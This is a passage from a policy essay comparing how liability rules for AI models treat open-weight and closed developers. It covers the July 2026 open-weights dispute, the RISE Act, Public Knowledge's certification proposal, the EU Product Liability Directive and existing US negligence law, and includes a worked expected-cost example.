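A liability rule that applies equally to open and closed developers can still affect them differently. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, warned that liability for what users do would fall hardest on open developers, who have the least control over use. A closed developer can monitor its customers, refuse requests and close accounts, and by 2023 some were confident enough to promise to cover their customers' copyright liability. An open developer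 has none of these controls after release, and a rule that made it liable for content from modified versions of its model might deter it from releasing anything.

The same policy brief said there was still limited evidence that open models posed extra danger compared with closed ones or a search engine. That judgment is now dated. Uren reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The point about control still holds, because it follows from what a release is.

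Differences in wealth make the inequality worse. Nobel and colleagues note that small open-source teams often lack the reserves or insurance to survive a lawsuit, so a blunt rule could leave the field to the largest firms. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, raises the same worry about AI companies generally, that the richest may be able to insure themselves while new competitors cannot. Both are predictions about incentives, without figures to support them.

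Nobel and colleagues also point out that published system prompts, logs and safety tests give an injured person a "paper trail" for proving negligence, so a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to publish less. Clause 1 would partly solve this problem. They suggest safe harbours for the disclosures needed to audit a model, combined with penalties for recklessly distributing dangerous components. Clause 1 cannot separate the two, because it offers a single reward that a developer gets only by handing over everything, including the parts most useful to an attacker.

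The trouble with the argument from control is that an open developer gives up control on purpose. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing system Drupal, has a more careful version in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 post on dri.es. He would assign responsibility according to the decisions each party makes:

- The model's developer answers for training, testing and the decision to release.
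- The site that distributes the model answers for showing where the files came from and checking that they are intact.
- The company that builds a product answers for what data and tools the model can reach, and for which actions need a person's approval.
- The user answers for deliberate misuse.

Drupal already works roughly like this, he says. The owner of a fraudulent website that runs on Drupal is responsible for it, while the Drupal project is responsible for preparing a fix and warning users when somebody privately reports a security hole.

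Buytaert says he is "firmly in the open-weights camp", but his principle does not lead to Clause 1. A developer that skipped its safety tests controlled that decision, and publishing the training data afterwards doesn't change that. His comparison with bars goes further. In many US states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though it controlled only the last drink and not the car. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Buytaert accepts that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release might be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

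That seems a better test than full immunity or liability for every misuse. It is close to Choi's negligence standard, and it would let a careful open developer defend itself by showing what it tested before release. The hospital may still go uncompensated, since the user who bears most of the blame will often be untraceable or unable to pay.

### A release decision in numbers

Clause 1 can give a developer a financial reason to open its model. Suppose that opening a new model fully enough to satisfy Clause 1 would cost the developer $100 million in profit. If the model stays closed, there is a 2% chance that it causes $10 billion in damage, for which the developer would be liable under Clause 2. The expected liability is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. Opening the model would cost half that, so the developer would open it.

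Whether this is good for everyone else depends on how opening the model changes the risk. Attackers might use the weights and raise the chance of harm to 3%, or outsiders might inspect the model, find its faults and cut the chance to 0.5%.

| Choice | Chance of harm | Expected damage | Lost profit | Total expected cost | Developer's expected cost under Clause 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 2% | $200m | $0 | $200m | $200m |
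| Open, and attackers gain more | 3% | $300m | $100m | $400m | $100m |
| Open, and inspection helps more | 0.5% | $50m | $100m | $150m | $100m |

The developer opens the model in both cases, although in the first this doubles the total cost. Opening lowers the total only if it brings the chance of harm below 1%, and Clause 1 gives the developer no financial reason to find out whether it will. The developer would have a reason if it had to pay for the damage whether or not it opened the model. It would then compare the $200 million total for staying closed with the $400 million or $150 million total for opening, and choose the lower one.

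The example counts lost profit as a cost to society, which favors staying closed. Users would gain some of that profit by getting the model free, and if they gained all of it, opening would be worthwhile at any risk below 2%. The example also assumes that a court would attribute the harm to normal use and that the developer could pay the damages in full. A developer worth $3 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected damages from staying closed would be at most $60 million. That is less than the $100 million profit, so it would stay closed, and any victims would not be fully compensated.

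### The dispute of July 2026

The same disagreement about whether openness makes models safer became a public fight in summer 2026. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors. US officials also accused Chinese open-weight developers of copying American models, and threatened sanctions.

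Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August.

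The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that open models let many people find weaknesses and build safeguards, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. This argument applies Geer's self-protection premise on a larger scale. The signatories ask for public investment in computing power and training data, and oppose "premature restrictions". They do not propose Geer's bargain, since they never mention liability, either as something openness should remove or as something closed developers should accept.

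Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones.

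Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access favours defenders. He thought it at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to produce. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. In the invented example above, the developer might use such a test to find out whether opening the model would raise the risk to 3%. Mishcon de Reya considers the proposal defensible but notes that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and argues that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

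Amodei's statement does not mention liability either. He is concerned with preventing harm, and damages are a poor remedy for a pandemic that no company could afford to pay for. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, likewise concludes that rules that apply before harm occurs are urgently needed, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks.

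In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, explains why he is not seeking a ban. He describes himself as neutral and expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually. For now, closed models are about six months ahead, which gives some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. He also thinks that governments resist preparing for disasters and then overreact to the first small one. He therefore argues that campaigners should save their influence for dangers that might give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He expects plenty of warning from criminal hacking, and also from bioterrorism, because most attempts so far have killed nobody and AI should make attackers slightly better before it makes them vastly better. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast,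 that the warning might not come in time.

Alexander mentions lawsuits only in passing in his forecast. He expects criminals with open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, after which "some tech companies with silly names will get sued for allowing security breaches". He means the companies that were hacked, and he doesn't discuss whether they or their customers should be able to recover anything from the model's developer.

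## Laws and bills that link liability to openness or disclosure

Lawmakers and campaigners have begun to settle who should pay when an AI model does damage, and some of their answers depend on what the developer discloses. In the United States, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*) would give immunity to developers that publish certain documents. Garcia and colleagues at Public Knowledge proposed lenient treatment for open models that pass safety tests. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) exempts some free and open-source software. None of the three texts mentions Geer or Kamp, so any resemblance to their rule is not evidence of their influence.

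| | Geer's rule | RISE Act | Public Knowledge | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer disclose? | Complete, buildable source code | Descriptions of the model and its instructions | Weights and as much else as possible, plus a pass in safety tests | Nothing in advance, but relevant evidence if sued |
| To whom? | Each customer | The public, with a guide for professional users | The public | The person suing |
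| What protection follows? | A refund at most | Immunity for errors in professional work | The lenient treatment that ordinary software gets | None |
| Who can still sue? | Read literally, nobody, beyond the refund | Victims of recklessness or fraud, or of use outside professional work | Not spelled out | Individuals, for injury or damage to private property or data |
| What if the developer does not disclose? | It owes all damage in normal use | Existing law applies | Closed developers carry more responsibility | The court presumes a defect |

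### The RISE Act

Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It covers AI products that "learned professionals" use in serving clients. These are people, such as doctors and lawyers, who need a licence to practise, owe clients a duty of care and exercise their own judgment. The bill would make a developer that meets its conditions immune from civil claims over the product's errors in that work. It counts a false or misleading output as an error only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm, so the immunity covers the cases in which a negligence claim would be strongest.

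The developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product. The *model card* describes the sources of the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards, at least as rigorously as competitors do. The *model specification* contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the system prompt and any other text hidden from the user, any "constitution" (a document of guiding principles) used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

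A developer would not have to disclose code, weights or the training data itself, so it could keep its model closed and still qualify. But the specification would reveal things that open-weight developers often keep private, such as the instructions to raters. In Geer's terms, the bill requires the parts of the source that a person can read, but not the parts needed to rebuild it. It also doesn't give the professional the right to disable anything.

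The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification if it justifies each redaction in writing. The bill assigns no agency to check those justifications, so presumably a court would examine them only after somebody sued. The developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a material new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

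Immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Most state-law claims about errors in professional work would fail, but claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would still be allowed.

Suppose a developer carelessly never tests its model on one kind of tumour, and the model misses such a tumour when a radiologist uses it. The patient cannot sue the developer for negligence. The patient can sue the radiologist, but will probably lose if the radiologist read the documentation and used the model sensibly. The patient, who never saw the documentation, then bears the loss. Under Geer's rule, the developer of a closed model would have to pay.

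Under the bill, developers inform a more suitable person than they would under Clause 1. A radiologist is trained to judge a diagnosis and has a legal duty to the patient, whereas Geer's typical customer has neither. This works for limitations that the developer knows about. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The RISE Act eases part of that problem, because admitting a weakness no longer exposes a developer to a negligence suit. But the 30-day period starts only when the developer discovers a failure, and a developer that doesn't look will discover fewer. The bill also removes a reason to look, since the developer is no longer liable for ordinary carelessness in these cases. The model card must describe how the developer tested the product, which may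 expose some gaps, but this is a weak substitute for that incentive.

The bill has an equivalent of Clause 1, with different disclosures, but no equivalent of Clause 2, because a developer that publishes nothing stays under existing law.

### Public Knowledge's certification scheme

Garcia and colleagues come closer to Geer in treating secrecy as a reason for more responsibility. They argue that companies that keep models closed for commercial gain should meet a higher standard of accountability, because closed systems avoid public scrutiny. They would also scale each developer's responsibilities to its resources and to the risks and openness of its product.

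However, openness alone would not give a developer immunity, and they describe it as "not a free pass to innovate irresponsibly". An open model would first have to pass testing and certification. Its developer would then count as having met its duty of care and would face the lenient rules that apply to traditional software. Certification would be voluntary, but the developer of an uncertified open model would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

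This is closer to Dempsey's safe harbour for careful makers than to Clause 1. Garcia and colleagues cite a precursor other than Geer's proposal, a 2016 article by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. As Ramakrishnan summarises it, Scherer would ordinarily impose strict liability for AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe.

The scheme leaves out important details, including who would run the tests and how open a model must be to qualify. For closed models, it proposes more accountability than the software industry has now but no specific liability rule. As the scheme is written, a university that released an uncertified open model would be strictly liable, while a company with a closed model might still face only negligence claims. This is a strange result for a proposal meant to reward openness, and it would be worse if the test were expensive.

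Garcia and colleagues compare certification to the safety standards for cars and medicines. In the United States, a car maker that complies with federal safety standards can still be sued under state law, and a drug maker can sometimes be sued even if its drug was approved. The comparison therefore supports testing before release more than it supports lighter liability afterwards.

Under this scheme, the hospital attacked with an open model would have a strong claim if the model was uncertified, since such misuse is foreseeable. If the model was certified, the hospital would have to prove negligence against a developer that had officially met its duty of care. But someone would have tested the model, which Clause 1 does not require.

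### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU directive is the only one of the three that is law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear how far its definition of a product covered software. An open-weight model released by a company in 2025 will mostly remain under the old rules, unless someone modifies it substantially and puts it on the market again.

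The new text counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. It imposes strict liability for defects, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The directive treats the "mere source code of software" as information, so it is not a product. An open-weight developer might argue that a file of weights is also information. That argument would probably fail because people download weights to run them, but the directive doesn't mention weights.

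#### Openness or non-commercial supply

The exemption covers free and open-source software, but only if its makers develop or supply it "outside the course of a commercial activity". Whether the directive applies depends almost entirely on commercial activity rather than openness, because it covers only products that someone places on the market or puts into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a closed program with no business purpose therefore also falls outside the directive, while a company that sells a fully open model is covered.

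The directive covers products supplied in the course of business "whether in return for payment or free of charge", including those given away in a sponsoring campaign. It treats the supply of open-source software as commercial if the software is provided in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Non-profit organisations are normally exempt, and putting code in an open repository does not by itself count as commercial.

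A company that gives away a model's weights and earns money by renting out a hosted version would probably be liable for defects in the free download, because the download looks like part of its business. Guidance on a related EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, supports this reading. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* lists "monetising services through software" among the activities that the European Commission treats as commercial under that law. The case is harder if a company sells nothing connected with the weights, but it may well be giving them away to attract customers or weaken a competitor, which a court could reasonably call commercial too.

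The company might also fail the openness test. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal, sets out how several laws define openness. The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The Product Liability Directive refers to openly shared source code, which an open-weight release may not include, so a model could count as open under the AI Act but not under the directive.

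A manufacturer that builds exempt open-source software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Denning proposed much the same division in 2015. Under Geer's rule, the manufacturer could avoid liability by passing the source code on to its customers. The EU directive does not allow this, because neither a contract nor a national law may limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A developer also cannot protect itself with the sort of documentation that the RISE Act rewards. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

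#### Damage, misuse and modified models

Clause 2 covers "whatever damage" the software causes. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for work and purely financial loss. The insurer whose model deletes a week of claims and the warehouse whose records disappear could not claim under it, and would have to rely on a contract or on national negligence law.

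A patient injured during the attack on the hospital could in principle bring a claim, but would have trouble blaming the AI model. The directive takes account of foreseeable misuse, but one passage describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Attacking a hospital is predictable but unlawful. The patient might have a stronger claim against the maker of the hospital's software if a security flaw let the attacker in, because a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing to the criminal who exploited its defect. Geer's USB example has the same result.

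The treatment of later changes could cause trouble for open developers, but it also helps them. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within its control. The provider of a closed model keeps that control for as long as it runs the service. An open-weight developer cannot reach the copies people have downloaded, which helps it keep the defence.

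But "control" also includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification of the product, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify it. A claimant could therefore argue that the original developer remains responsible for a dangerous fine-tuned version. The developer would reply that a general licence isn't consent to a particular change, and that a company which substantially modifies a model and markets it becomes a manufacturer itself. The developer's reading seems more sensible, but the definition allows either. If the claimant won, giving others the freedom to modify a model would increase its developer's liability.

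#### Disclosure after the damage

The directive does connect disclosure with liability, but at a later stage than Geer's proposal does. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that this is likely. One example in the directive is a claim that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

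This suits AI models better than Clause 1 in one respect, because the injured person doesn't need to have received anything before the accident or to understand the weights. But the evidence goes to one claimant in one case, so it does little to help other people find the fault before it hurts them.

#### National laws

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By mid-August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills, according to the updated *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before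 the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Private parties generally cannot rely on a directive against each other until their country has implemented it, so an Austrian victim may have to rely on the older law for a time.

National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. It lets manufacturers escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may withhold that defence in some circumstances. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept it, sometimes with exceptions, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often cannot explain a failure even afterwards. Under the directive, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that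 behavior causes.

The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022, but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

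### What US law already imposes

American developers already face liability, without any exchange of the kind Geer proposed. Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to them. Negligence covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. Developers who publish their source still owe a duty of care, so a careless open release can lead to a claim, as can a failure to protect weights from theft.

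It is unsettled whether the stricter rules of product liability apply, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a suit against Character Technologies over a chatbot go ahead, but the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle. Even if courts treat models as products, Ramakrishnan expects many open-source releases to fall outside product liability, which depends on commercial sale or distribution. American and European law could therefore both come to base liability more on whether a release is commercial than on whether it is open.

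Negligence law also has gaps. Ramakrishnan argues that a customer defrauded by a company's malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no claim under current doctrine, because the loss is purely financial. He wants courts to recognise a duty not to carelessly release an AI agent whose acts would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. He also thinks a jury should be allowed to find negligence from a plain malfunction alone. This is a milder version of the idea in Geer's USB example, in which the damage itself shows that the product is defective.

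California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The law does not create a new claim, so an injured person still needs a ground such as negligence or a defective product. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would go further by letting people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability. Another bill, the RISE Act, would remove some of the claims that people can bring now.
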